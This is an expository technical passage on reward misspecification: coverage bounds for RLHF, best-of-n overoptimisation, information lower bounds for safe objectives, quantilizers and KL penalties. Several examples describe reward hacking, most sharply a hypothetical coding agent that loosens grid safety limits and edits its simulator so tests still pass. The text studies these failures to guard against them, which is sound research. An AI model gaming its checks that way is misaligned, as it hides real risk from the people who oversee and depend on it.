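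A high correlation between the proxy and the true objective does not prevent this loss either. In early experiments, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested nine proxies in four simulated environments: road traffic, the response to an epidemic, insulin dosing and a video game. With five of the proxies, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable, although the proxy and true reward were strongly correlated in most cases.

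In one traffic simulation, the objective was a short average journey time and the proxy was a high average speed, which is a good guide to journey time in ordinary traffic. Agents with small networks learned to merge onto the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with larger networks learned to stop on the ramp, so the many cars on the highway kept their speed and the average speed rose. But the passengers in the stopped cars never arrived, so a higher average speed no longer meant shorter journeys.

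### From average error to error under a new policy

To limit such losses, we need to know how far the trained policy's behaviour departs from the data. Let P be the distribution of prompts and replies on which developers fitted the proxy, and Q the distribution that the trained policy produces. For each prompt and reply, let w be its probability under Q divided by its probability under P, and let e be the proxy's error, r̂ − r*. The amount by which the proxy overrates the trained policy is the average of e under Q, which equals the average of w·e under P. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

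E_Q[e] = E_P[w·e] ≤ √(E_P[w²]) · √(E_P[e²])

The first factor is the *coverage coefficient* C, and the second is the root mean squared error on the data. C also equals √(1 + χ²), where χ² is the average of (w − 1)² under P, a standard measure of the distance between two distributions. This follows because w averages 1 under P, so the average of (w − 1)² is E_P[w²] − 1.

If the policy matches the data exactly, w is always 1 and C is 1. If it gives only replies of a certain type, which make up a share q of the data, and is otherwise unchanged, then C = 1/√q. For example, a policy that gives only the most flattering 4% of replies has a C of 5. If the policy writes something that never occurs in the data, C is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

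In the million-action case, q is one in a million, so C is 1,000. The root mean squared error is 0.001, and the product of the two is 1, exactly the amount by which the proxy overrates the chosen action. The bound is exact here because the proxy is wrong only about the action the policy takes. In general, it is exact when the error is proportional to w, so that the proxy is most wrong where the policy has moved furthest from the data.

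*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) uses this inequality in a bound for language models trained on human feedback. Such training usually subtracts a penalty from each reply's score to keep the trained policy near the reference policy. The penalty is β·ℓ, where ℓ is the logarithm of the ratio of the reply's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the reference policy. Developers often clip ℓ to [−τ, τ] because a few extreme values can destabilize training.

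The developers measure the average score minus the clipped penalty on n prompts with K replies each. They want to know the expected true reward minus the exact penalty. For a policy fixed in advance, rewards between 0 and 1 and probability at least 1 − δ, the two differ by at most

(1 + 2βτ)·(√(log(4/δ) / 2n) + √(log(4/δ) / 2nK)) + C·√L + β·E|ℓ − ℓ_τ|

where L is the reward model's mean squared error on its training distribution and ℓ_τ is the clipped value of ℓ. The part with the square roots of n and nK is the sampling error, which comes from Hoeffding's inequality. The term C·√L is the reward-shift error, and the remaining term is the effect of clipping.

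As an invented example, suppose β is 0.05, τ is 10, δ is 0.05 and each prompt gets 4 replies. The reward model has a root mean squared error of 0.1, and C is 5. For one reply in a hundred, ℓ falls outside the clipping range, by an average of 5.

| Prompts | Sampling | Reward shift | Clipping | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.044 | 0.5 | 0.0025 | 0.547 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.004 | 0.5 | 0.0025 | 0.507 |

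Using a hundred times as many prompts hardly changes the total, because more prompts improve only the estimate of how the reward model scores the policy, not the accuracy of the scores themselves.

Clipping at a lower τ reduces the sampling error but distorts the penalty more. Tang and colleagues show that the bound is tightest when developers clip a share of replies equal to twice the bracketed term with the two square roots, which is about 4.4% with 10,000 prompts.

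The same paper extends the bound to policies selected with the help of the evaluation data. This adds a PAC-Bayes complexity term to the sampling error only. Choosing the best of 100 saved versions of the model would raise the sampling error from 0.044 to 0.066. The reward-shift error depends on a policy's distance from the data, not on how many alternatives the developers considered. A very short list of policies can therefore have a small sampling error but an enormous reward-shift error if one of the policies always takes the millionth action.

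C also reflects changes in the prompts. Tang and colleagues show that C is at most the product of a coefficient for prompts and one for replies. If the share of messages about late parcels rises from 10% in the training data to 30% before Christmas, the coefficient for prompts is √(0.3²/0.1 + 0.7²/0.9) = 1.2. With a coefficient of 5 for replies, C could reach 6. Developers can reduce C by collecting new labels on the trained policy's own replies, although further training then changes the policy again.

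### An error that the labels do not show

The quantity L compares the reward model with the true reward. Tang and colleagues note that developers typically can't observe L directly from preference labels. These labels don't show whether a constant has been added to the score of every reply to the same prompt, but such a constant does no harm.

The labellers' own mistakes are more serious. Suppose again that evaluators approve every persuasive falsehood, that such answers make up 3% of the data, and that the reward model reproduces the evaluators' judgments exactly. The model's measured error on new labels is zero, so a developer who used that figure in the bound would calculate a reward-shift error of zero. But the model's mean squared error against the truth, L, is 0.03, so √L is 0.173. If training produces a policy that writes only persuasive falsehoods, C is 1/√0.03 = 5.77, and C·√L is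 1. The reward model gives this policy the highest possible score, but the policy's true reward is zero.

### What no method can avoid

The bound on the proxy's error for one policy leads to a bound on regret. Since the regret is at most the error for the chosen policy minus the error for the best one, it is at most

(C(π̂) + C(π*)) · √L

Developers can keep C(π̂) small by penalizing departures from the reference policy, but C(π*) doesn't depend on how they train. C(π*) is large if the best replies are rare in the data, and the proxy can then score those replies too low with little effect on its average accuracy.

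Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that this dependence is unavoidable. They consider any method that sees only the proxy's scores and the reference policy's replies and probabilities. For any C of at least 4 that the reference policy allows, there is a combination of true reward, proxy and comparison policy for which the method's regret is at least

(1/4) · C · √L

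The comparison policy has a coverage coefficient of at most C. Huang and colleagues, and Lee and colleagues in their lower bound, put the coefficient under the square root, so their coefficient corresponds to C². With C = 5 and a root mean squared error of 0.1, the regret is at least 0.125. More computation cannot lower this bound, because two different true rewards can be compatible with the same proxy and the same average error.

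### Choosing the best of n replies

*Best-of-n* selection is a simple way to optimize a proxy. The reference policy generates n replies to a prompt, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Developers can increase n to optimize harder, and the coverage coefficient depends only on n.

Let u be the share of the reference policy's replies that score below a given reply. For a random reply, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n, all the other n − 1 replies have to score lower, so w = n·u^(n−1). The average of w² is then the integral of n²u^(2n−2) from 0 to 1, and

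C = √(n² / (2n − 1)) = n / √(2n − 1)

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the equivalent formula χ² = (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). If replies can have the same score, C is at most this large.

For large n, C is close to √(n/2). If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the reward model's root mean squared error is 0.1, the bound on how much the proxy overrates the chosen reply reaches 1 near n = 200 and is vacuous beyond that. Halving the error would move this point to about n = 800.

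To see how close the bound comes to an actual loss, suppose 1% of replies have a true reward of 0 and a proxy score of 1. The proxy scores all the others correctly, and their true rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The proxy's root mean squared error is then 0.1. Best-of-n picks a bad reply whenever the n replies include one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99^n.

| n | C | Limit on overestimate | Actual overestimate | True reward |
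|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.77 |
| 16 | 2.9 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| 64 | 5.7 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| 200 | 10.0 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 22.4 | 2.24 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The true reward peaks at 0.82 with about ten replies and then falls towards zero, while the average proxy score keeps rising. With 64 replies, the policy is barely better than one that doesn't use the reward model.

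Huang and colleagues prove that this pattern is typical of the worst case. Their upper bound on the regret of best-of-n has two terms. The first shrinks in proportion to 1/n, as good replies become more likely to appear among the candidates, and the second grows in proportion to √n times the root mean squared error. They also construct problems in which the regret grows at that second rate, up to logarithmic factors. In an experiment on grade-school math problems, best-of-n selection with an imperfect reward model first raised the accuracy of several language models and then lowered it as n increased.

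The distribution of the errors matters as much as their average size. If the errors were independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, the optimizer's curse formula would limit the overestimate at n = 200 to 0.1 × √(2 log 200) = 0.33. The coverage bound allows 1.00 because it also applies to reward models that are nearly always right and occasionally completely wrong. A developer who knows only the mean squared error can't tell whether their reward model has many small errors or a few large ones.

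### When the class of reward models matters

The coverage bound allows the reward model's errors to lie anywhere. An older result from *domain adaptation*, the study of rules learned on one distribution and applied to another, accounts for the kinds of errors the class of rules can make. Ben-David and colleagues (2010) proved it in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*.

Consider rules that classify replies as acceptable or not. Let e_S(h) be the error rate of a rule h on the data and e_T(h) its error rate on the replies it meets in deployment. Let D be the largest difference, over all pairs of rules in the class, between how often the two rules disagree on the data and how often they disagree in deployment. Finally, let λ be the lowest sum of the two error rates that any single rule in the class achieves. Then every rule in the class satisfies

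e_T(h) ≤ e_S(h) + D + λ

For the proof, let g be the rule that achieves λ. In deployment, h can be wrong only where g is wrong or where h and g disagree. Their rate of disagreement in deployment is at most D higher than on the data, where they disagree only if at least one of them is wrong. The deployment error of h is therefore at most e_T(g) + D + e_S(h) + e_S(g), which equals e_S(h) + D + λ because the two error rates of g add up to λ.

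The million-action case also meets this bound exactly. If the class contains both the proxy and the correct rule, λ is zero. The two rules disagree on one action in a million in the data and on every action in deployment, so D is 0.999999. Adding the proxy's error of 0.000001 on the data gives 1, which is the proxy's error in deployment.

A more limited class of rules could have exposed the mistake. Suppose every rule in the class had to treat all the actions within each block of 100,000 alike. Any two different rules would then disagree on at least 10% of the data. If the class still contained the correct rule, any wrong rule would err on at least that much of the data, and the developers would notice.

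Developers can estimate D without knowing any right answers, since it depends only on disagreements between rules. But estimating λ requires correct labels from deployment, and no amount of data from the original distribution reduces it. If a change in refund policy reverses the right answer to 10% of messages but doesn't affect which messages arrive, D is zero. Any rule is then wrong about each of those messages either before or after the change, so λ is at least 10%.

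The same formula covers biased labels. We can treat the evaluators' judgments as the labels on the data and the truth as the labels in deployment. The answers are the same in both, so D is again zero. If the evaluators are wrong about 3% of answers, every rule disagrees with either the evaluators or the truth on each of those answers, so λ is at least 3%. If the class contains the correct rule, λ is exactly 3%, and the bound becomes the earlier one, in which the true error rate is at most the measured rate plus the share of wrong labels.

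Domain adaptation usually assumes that the new distribution is given. For an agent, the distribution depends on the policy, and training selects the policy for its high proxy score. A value of D measured on last month's replies applies only to last month's policy. To guarantee the result before training, developers would need a bound on D that holds for every policy the optimizer might choose. In the million-action case, those policies include the one that always takes the single wrong action.

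## How much information a safe objective needs

A coverage bound assumes a proxy whose average error is known. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) instead ask how much a designer must tell an agent about the true objective before the agent can safely maximize the resulting proxy. They prove a lower bound on this information, which can be millions of bits. If the proxy carries less information than that, a highly capable agent does worse by maximizing it than by choosing a policy blindly.

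### An agent that knows the world but not the goal

In their model, the policy and the environment determine the probability of each *outcome*, which is a complete record of what happens. For a coding agent, an outcome would include every prompt, piece of data and log entry the agent will ever see. The true reward r* scores each outcome between −1 and 1, regardless of how the agent brought it about. Marklund and colleagues call such objectives *consequentialist*.

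The agent knows exactly how its environment works and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward r̂. The designer knows r* but fixes the proxy in advance, without knowing the environment.

The *mutual information* I(r*; r̂) is the number of bits by which knowing the proxy reduces uncertainty about the true reward. If the designer sends a message of k bits and the agent builds its proxy from that message alone, I(r*; r̂) is at most k. For example, a label that marks the better of two randomly chosen replies carries at most one bit, so a thousand such labels convey at most a thousand bits.

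Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing two kinds of ignorance. In the first, the policy is chosen with no information about the environment or the true reward. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over and stay there, which is useless but harmless. The best expected true reward from a policy chosen this way is V₀.

The second is a reward function chosen with no information, which an agent with full knowledge of the environment then maximizes. For example, a superintelligent robot might rearrange the world to get high scores from an untrained network, which would probably be terrible for people. The best expected true reward in this case is V̄, and its standard deviation is σ̄. Marklund and colleagues assume that V̄ is at least zero, and they call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V†, which can be anywhere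 from V̄ + σ̄/2 to V₀.

They give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. V₀ is roughly the value of the grid as people run it today, because random code changes would rarely get past review. Suppose the proxy rewards few outages and good results in simulation tests. A capable agent could loosen the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns and edit the simulator so the tests still pass. This would lower the outage count but raise the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

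The theorem does not show that V̄ is far below V₀ in the real world. In later work on defining catastrophe, Marklund and colleagues call a similar reference value problematic because it depends on what an agent with an unrelated goal would probably do in a particular environment.

### The lower bound

The *attainability* of an outcome is the highest probability with which any policy can produce it. Let p be the largest expected attainability of any outcome, averaged over the environments the agent might face. Theorem 1 makes two assumptions about the true reward: the rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, and they are independent of what the agent can attain. If the agent's expected true reward is at least V†, then

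I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) · KL(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

The Kullback-Leibler term is

KL(a ‖ b) = a·log₂(a/b) + (1 − a)·log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b))

This quantity is roughly the number of bits needed to raise the chance of a good result in a single choice from the uninformed level, b = V̄ + σ̄/2, to the threshold, a. If b is 0.01 and a is 0.5, it is 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99), or about 2.3 bits. If it is also true that no outcome has an expected attainability above one in a million, the proxy must carry at least 2.3 million bits about the true reward.

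| Uninformed level | p = 1/1,000 | p = 1/1,000,000 | p = 1/1,000,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2,300 bits | 2.3 million bits | 2.3 billion bits |
| 0.000001 | 9,000 bits | 9.0 million bits | 9.0 billion bits |

Attainability affects the bound far more than the uninformed level does. If some outcome were attainable in every environment, p would be 1 and the bound would drop to 2.3 bits, because the designer would only have to specify one safe outcome. The requirement is large because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be possible.

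A file of 2.3 million bits is under 300 kilobytes, but collecting that much information through comparisons would take at least 2.3 million of them. Marklund and colleagues suggest that a coding agent might require far more information, since specifying a single outcome might take terabytes and the designer might need to list millions or billions of outcomes.

The KL term depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how much data it takes to record one in full, so the figure of terabytes does not follow from the theorem. If one record in a thousand is safe, picking out a safe one takes about 10 bits, even if each record fills terabytes. The term would reach terabytes only if a large part of the detail in each record had to be exactly right.

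### The proof in a toy case

Marklund and colleagues also prove the bound for a simple case. Suppose every outcome is either safe, with a reward of 1, or unsafe, with a reward of 0. Each outcome is safe with probability 0.01 and attainable with probability 1/L, and all these events are independent. An agent that maximizes an uninformed reward then produces a safe outcome 1% of the time.

We can suppose, however, that 90% of policies lead to safe outcomes, so V₀ is 0.9. This is possible because there are infinitely many policies and outcomes. The assumption reflects the idea that doing serious harm takes competence.

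The proof has five steps:

1. Put each outcome at random into one of L groups, then draw one group at random and let its members be the attainable outcomes. Each outcome is still attainable with probability 1/L, independently of the others, so this is the same problem as before.
2. The designer fixes the proxy before the draw. The proxy therefore already determines what the agent would choose from each group, namely the member with the highest proxy score. Let vᵢ be the probability that the choice from group i is safe. The agent's expected reward V̂ is the average of these probabilities.
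3. A choice made without information about the true reward is safe with probability 0.01. To be safe with probability vᵢ, the choice has to carry at least KL(vᵢ ‖ 0.01) bits about the rewards in group i.
4. Rewards in different groups are independent, so information about one group is no help with another. The proxy must therefore carry at least the sum of these amounts over all L groups.
5. The KL term is a convex function of vᵢ, so for a given average V̂ the sum is smallest when all the vᵢ are equal. The total is therefore at least L · KL(V̂ ‖ 0.01). If V̂ is at least 0.5, this is at least 2.3 bits for each of the L groups.

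The general theorem has the extra σ̄/2 because true rewards can be negative there.

In the toy case, the lower bound is close to what the designer needs. The designer can number the outcomes and list the safe ones by recording the distance from each to the next, which takes about 8 bits per distance on average. With L at one million, a list of 693,000 safe outcomes has an even chance of including at least one attainable outcome. The list takes 5.6 million bits, about 2.4 times the lower bound. Marklund and colleagues describe such a list as a contingency plan.

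### What the designer knows, and what the objective scores

The contingency plan is necessary only because the designer must choose the objective before knowing which outcomes are attainable. If the designer in the toy case knew this, they could name a single safe, attainable outcome using about 8 bits instead of 5.6 million. Developers usually know some of what is attainable. For example, they can collect new labels on the trained policy's own replies, which show them part of what the agent can do.

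Marklund and colleagues accept that setting the objective once is not the best approach. They suggest that the designer could give feedback while the agent acts, and that the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of and learn from its surroundings what the designer wants. Their theorem doesn't cover such an agent, and they leave open when updating the objective in these ways would prevent catastrophe.

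The theorem also excludes objectives that score actions directly, such as training an agent to imitate people or rewarding the parcel assistant for opening the order record before it makes a promise. Marklund and colleagues claim in their abstract that the results apply to any objective that modern industrial pipelines produce. But they concede in their conclusion that developers often stop reinforcement learning early and deploy the system with fixed parameters, so the deployed system is not explicitly maximizing a consequentialist objective. It might still behave as if it were, a question they leave to future work. They also prove that an agent under tight enough limits can do better than V₀ with very little information.

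The theorem also assumes that the true reward is independent of which outcomes the agent can attain. This assumption fails if people have already made many bad outcomes hard to attain, for instance by installing mechanical breakers that no software can override. Safe outcomes would then be more common among the attainable ones than among outcomes in general, and the theorem would not apply.

In their later paper, Marklund and colleagues argue that the ordinary course of the world does carry information about human preferences. People have shaped their surroundings and still do, and they evolved to want things that were already there, such as oxygen. This argument doesn't contradict the assumption, because it is about what happens without the agent, while the assumption is about everything the agent could bring about. A very capable agent may be able to get around most of the barriers that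 people have built.

### Outcomes that resemble one another

The least realistic assumption is that different outcomes have independent rewards. It implies that an agent that knows a blackout in one town is bad could infer nothing about a blackout in the next town. A reward model could then predict labels for new outcomes no better than chance. Yet best-of-n selection with an imperfect reward model does improve new answers when n is small.

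Theorem 2 relaxes the assumption by dividing outcomes into known groups. Every outcome in a group has the same reward, and the rewards for different groups are independent, so the agent can generalize perfectly within a group but not at all between groups. The bound is the same, except that p is now the largest expected attainability of any group, where a group's expected attainability is the probability that a capable agent can produce at least one of its members.

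Marklund and colleagues argue that grouping outcomes probably doesn't make the requirement much smaller, even though a group is at least as attainable as any of its members. They consider an environment in which each policy leads to exactly one outcome, and they expect similar outcomes to be about equally attainable. In the extreme case, an agent that can produce one member of a group can produce all of them, so the group is no more attainable than a single outcome and the bound does not change.

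This argument depends on the members of a group being attainable together. If each is attainable in one environment out of a million, independently of the rest, larger groups reduce the requirement sharply:

| Outcomes per group | Bound if all are attainable together | Bound if each is attainable independently |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 million bits | 2.3 million bits |
| 1,000 | 2.3 million bits | 2,300 bits |
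| 1,000,000 | 2.3 million bits | 3.7 bits |

The independent case may be closer to the truth for details that the agent doesn't control. For example, a coding agent's outcomes include the prompts that users send. Two outcomes may differ only in the order of a few harmless prompts, and an environment that produces one order does not produce the other. The assumption of Marklund and colleagues better fits differences that the agent controls, such as variable names in its code.

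The number of groups also limits the bound. Whatever policy the agent follows, some group of outcomes must occur, so the groups' expected attainabilities add up to at least 1. With N groups, p is therefore at least 1/N, and the bound is at most N times the KL term. If people value only a thousand kinds of outcome differently, the bound in the example can't exceed about 2,300 bits. A bound of 2.3 million bits requires at least a million kinds of outcome with unrelated values.

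### Whether human preferences have structure

Learning theory usually starts from the opposite premise. A finite-class bound is informative only if a fairly small class contains a good rule, which requires the right answers in different cases to be related. *No-free-lunch theorems* describe what happens without such a relation. Under one of them, every learner's accuracy on unseen examples averages 50% across all possible ways of assigning two labels. Almost all of these assignments are random, so the labels in the sample contain no information about the rest. Theorem 1 makes much the same assumption about rewards.

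*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) argues that real problems are very different from random ones. It measures structure by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. Random data almost never have a short program. The probability that a random string can be produced by a program at least k bits shorter than the string is at most 2^(1−k), or about 10^−30 for k = 100.

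Goldblum and colleagues trained neural networks to predict the labels in real datasets, then compressed both the networks and their errors. For most of the tabular datasets they tried, and for two standard image collections, the compressed network and errors were together much shorter than the plain list of labels. They could therefore reject the hypothesis that these labels were random. However, the labels described things such as flight delays and the contents of pictures, not how good an outcome is.

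If preferences have similar structure, conveying them exactly may take little information. In an example from a later paper by Marklund and colleagues, an agent moves on a grid of 48 × 48 cells, and the reward for each cell depends only on its distance from one cell to seek and one to avoid. Each could be any of the 2,304 cells, so specifying the reward everywhere takes 2 × log₂ 2,304, or about 22 bits. An agent with this information can pick the best attainable outcome in any environment. The example illustrates their definition and is not meant as a claim about what people want.

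The lower bound and learning theory are consistent because they apply to different kinds of true reward. Which one applies depends on whether rewards are independent between groups. A compression test like the one Goldblum and colleagues used could provide evidence about this. Suppose people judge a million outcomes as acceptable or not, with an even split. Listing the judgments directly takes a million bits. If a reward model compressed to 100,000 bits leaves only 0.6 bits of uncertainty per judgment, the model and the remaining uncertainty total 700,000 bits, and chance could not plausibly explain the difference.

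A more direct test would train the reward model on some kinds of outcome and check its predictions on others. If its predictions on the new kinds were no better than chance, that would support the premise of Theorem 2. If they kept getting more accurate as the training data covered more kinds, that would support the premise of learning theory.

Either test would have to include outcomes that a capable optimizer might bring about, because a short rule could fit judgments of everyday outcomes well and still fail badly in unfamiliar situations. As with errors in labels, exceptions to the rule would do little harm if they were scattered at random, but a test on everyday judgments would not detect exceptions concentrated among the outcomes with the highest proxy scores.

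### A proxy that leaves out something people value

Even if the true objective is simple, an incomplete proxy can cause unlimited losses. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by a list of features that a person values, such as the advertising revenue of a video site and the well-being of its community. The person's utility rises with every feature, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. The proxy also rises with each feature it includes, but it omits at least one. A robot then changes the world step by step until the proxy is at its maximum.

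For example, suppose a company divides 100 units of resources between revenue and well-being. The level of each feature is the natural logarithm of the units spent on it, so each additional unit adds less than the one before. True utility is the sum of the two levels, but the proxy counts only revenue.

| Units for revenue | Units for well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 3.91 | 7.82 |
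| 99 | 1 | 4.60 | 4.60 |
| 99.999 | 0.001 | 4.61 | −2.30 |
| 99.999999 | 0.000001 | 4.61 | −9.21 |

The robot always has an incentive to move the last remaining resources to revenue. The proxy rises by only 0.7 in total, while true utility falls without limit.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem gives the exact conditions for this. Utility and resource use must be continuous and increase with every feature. For every level u, the set of possible states with utility of at least u must also be bounded, even if we ignore any lower limits on the features. This means that a large enough change in any direction must be either impossible or very bad. If the set is bounded for every u, optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility down to any given level or below, provided that at least one omitted feature can fall far enough. If the set is unbounded for some u, a robot can maximize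 some incomplete proxy without such a loss, however low the features can go.

Diminishing returns are a typical reason for the condition to hold. If utility in the example were the total number of units spent, moving units from well-being to revenue would not change it, and the condition would fail. The condition also fails if utility has a lowest possible value, because every possible state then has at least that utility. The theorem is therefore about unlimited losses, whereas the true reward in Marklund and colleagues' paper never falls below −1.

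The company's objective consists of only two logarithms and a plus sign. A designer could add millions of bits of detail about how to measure revenue, and the proxy would still not account for well-being. A lower bound on information can therefore show that a proxy is unsafe, but no amount of information about the wrong features can make a proxy safe.

One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine is for the robot to leave every omitted feature unchanged. If it can, a proxy that matches true utility at those fixed levels is safe to maximize. But the robot would have to avoid affecting features that nobody has listed for it.

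The alternative is to replace the proxy regularly. If the company currently spends 80 units on revenue and 20 on well-being, an extra unit adds more utility if spent on well-being, so the proxy should reward only well-being for now. Utility rises until the split is even and falls after that, so the company has to change the proxy or stop the robot in time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that such updates improve utility if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with how often people can intervene. Without the assumption about waste, the only choice safe in the worst case is to switch the robot off immediately.

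## Limiting optimization to match what is known about the objective

Designers who can't improve a proxy further can still limit how hard the agent optimizes it. Structural risk minimization does this by restricting the set of policies, which controls only sampling error. Other methods keep the trained policy close to a reference policy whose behaviour people already accept. If no action becomes much more likely than it was under the reference policy, the expected harm can't become much larger, whatever is wrong with the proxy. These methods measure closeness in different ways, which affects how much harm remains possible.

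### Quantilizers

The simplest of these methods is Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) announced her work with the example of an agent that tries to win money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer ranks actions by their expected proxy reward and picks at random from the top fraction q, with each action weighted by its probability under a reference policy. With q = 0.01, it acts as the reference policy does in its best-scoring 1% of cases.

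Let P(a) be the probability that the reference policy takes action a. The quantilizer drops the actions outside the top fraction and multiplies the probabilities of the rest by 1/q, so it takes a with probability at most P(a)/q. For any cost c(a) that is never negative, its expected cost is therefore at most

(1/q) · Σ P(a)·c(a)

If the reference policy causes a catastrophe once in a million decisions and q is 0.01, the quantilizer causes one at most once in ten thousand decisions. This limit holds for any proxy, and the quantilizer reaches it when the proxy ranks every catastrophic action at the top.

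No policy with this guarantee has a higher expected proxy reward than the quantilizer. The guarantee must hold for every possible cost, including one that falls on a single action, so such a policy can't give any action more than 1/q times its reference probability. The quantilizer maximizes expected proxy reward under that cap by giving each action as much probability as the cap allows, starting with the top-ranked, until none is left.

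Ryan Carey's post *When to use quantilization* (2019) points out that the original setting assumes the hidden part of the utility is never positive. Suppose half of the available trading strategies have a hidden benefit of 1 and half have a hidden harm of 1, so that the average hidden effect under the reference policy is zero. If the harmful strategies score higher, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 always picks one of them. The limit still holds if we count only the harms, which average 0.5 under the reference policy and 1 under the quantilizer.

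The guarantee also applies to one choice at a time. An agent that quantilizes six successive actions with q = 0.1 can make a particular sequence a million times as likely as it is under the base distribution. The guarantee's factor stays at 10 if the agent picks a complete plan once, or if the total cost is a sum of costs that each depend on a single action.

We can apply a quantilizer to the earlier best-of-n example, in which the proxy gives the top score to the 1% of replies that are worthless:

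| q | Share of bad replies | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.50 |
| 0.14 | 7% | 0.87 |
| 0.05 | 20% | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 0.00 |

The quantilizer's true reward peaks at 0.87, compared with 0.82 for best-of-n selection. Best-of-n has a similar guarantee, because the chance that n candidates include a bad reply is at most n times the chance that a single candidate is bad. The quantilizer gets more reward under the same cap because it spreads its choices evenly over the top replies.

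GreaterWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. A developer can easily approximate one for short replies by generating 1,000 replies and picking one of the top ten at random. For long plans, the developer would need a reference policy that already produces whole plans people find acceptable.

### Penalties on KL divergence

Under the usual penalty for language models, developers choose the policy π that maximizes

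E_π[r̂] − β·KL(π ‖ P)

where KL(π ‖ P) is the average, over replies z from π, of log(π(z)/P(z)). The solution is

π_β(z) = P(z)·e^(r̂(z)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Marklund and colleagues prove this by rearranging the formula. It implies that r̂(z) equals β·log(π_β(z)/P(z)) + β·log Z, and substituting this into the objective gives β·log Z − β·KL(π ‖ π_β). A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions are the same, so π_β is the unique maximizer.

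With β = 0.1, if one reply scores 0.1 higher than another, training multiplies its probability relative to the other by 2.7. A difference of 1 multiplies the relative probability by 22,000. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, Z is at least 1, so training makes no reply more than e^(1/β) times as likely as before. The penalty then gives the same guarantee as a quantilizer, with e^(1/β) in place of 1/q. A β of about 0.22 corresponds to q = 0.01.

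A weaker penalty can make the policy worse than the one the developers started with. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example with three possible replies. The reward gives 60% of its weight to the true probability that a reply is acceptable and 40% to a spurious feature that the preference data happened to favour.

| Reply | Reference probability | True acceptability | Spurious feature | Reward |
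|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Hack | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Under the reference policy, the reward has a correlation of 0.88 with true acceptability. The exponential formula gives these results:

| β | Share of the hack | Expected true acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 2% | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.82 |
| 0.035 | 7% | 0.86 |
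| 0.01 | 23% | 0.78 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.55 |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 0.40 |

At first, training mainly replaces mediocre replies with good ones. Once the mediocre replies are almost gone, training can raise the reward only by replacing good replies with the hack. Below a β of about 0.008, the trained policy is worse than the reference policy. Gans also proves that if the reward equaled true acceptability, training would not lower expected acceptability at any β.

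### When the error has a heavy tail

The limit of e^(1/β) disappears if rewards have no upper bound. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the result then depends on how often the reference policy produces extreme scores. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential as t grows. The paper proves that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy and has a finite mean, some policies have both an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

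Suppose the proxy reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for every t ≥ 1, so its average is 1.5. A new policy raises the probability of exceeding one chosen t to 10/t, without changing the relative probabilities of replies on either side of that t.

| t | New probability of exceeding t | KL divergence | Average proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 16.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 16.5 |
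| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 16.5 |

In the last row, the policy behaves like the reference policy 99.999% of the time, yet its proxy reward is eleven times as high. If the extreme scores are errors and true utility has a light tail, the policy's true utility is almost the same as the reference policy's.

The general proof replaces 10/t with c/t. The average then rises by at least roughly c, while the KL divergence is at most about (c/t)·log(1/F), where F is the original probability of exceeding t. With a heavy tail, log(1/F) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t increases. If rewards are normally distributed, however, a KL divergence of 0.02 can raise their average by at most √(2 × 0.02) = 0.2 standard deviations.

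The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that, with a fixed β, the reward and the divergence would both keep growing, which may still produce useful behaviour. They think failure is more likely if developers hold the divergence at a fixed target.

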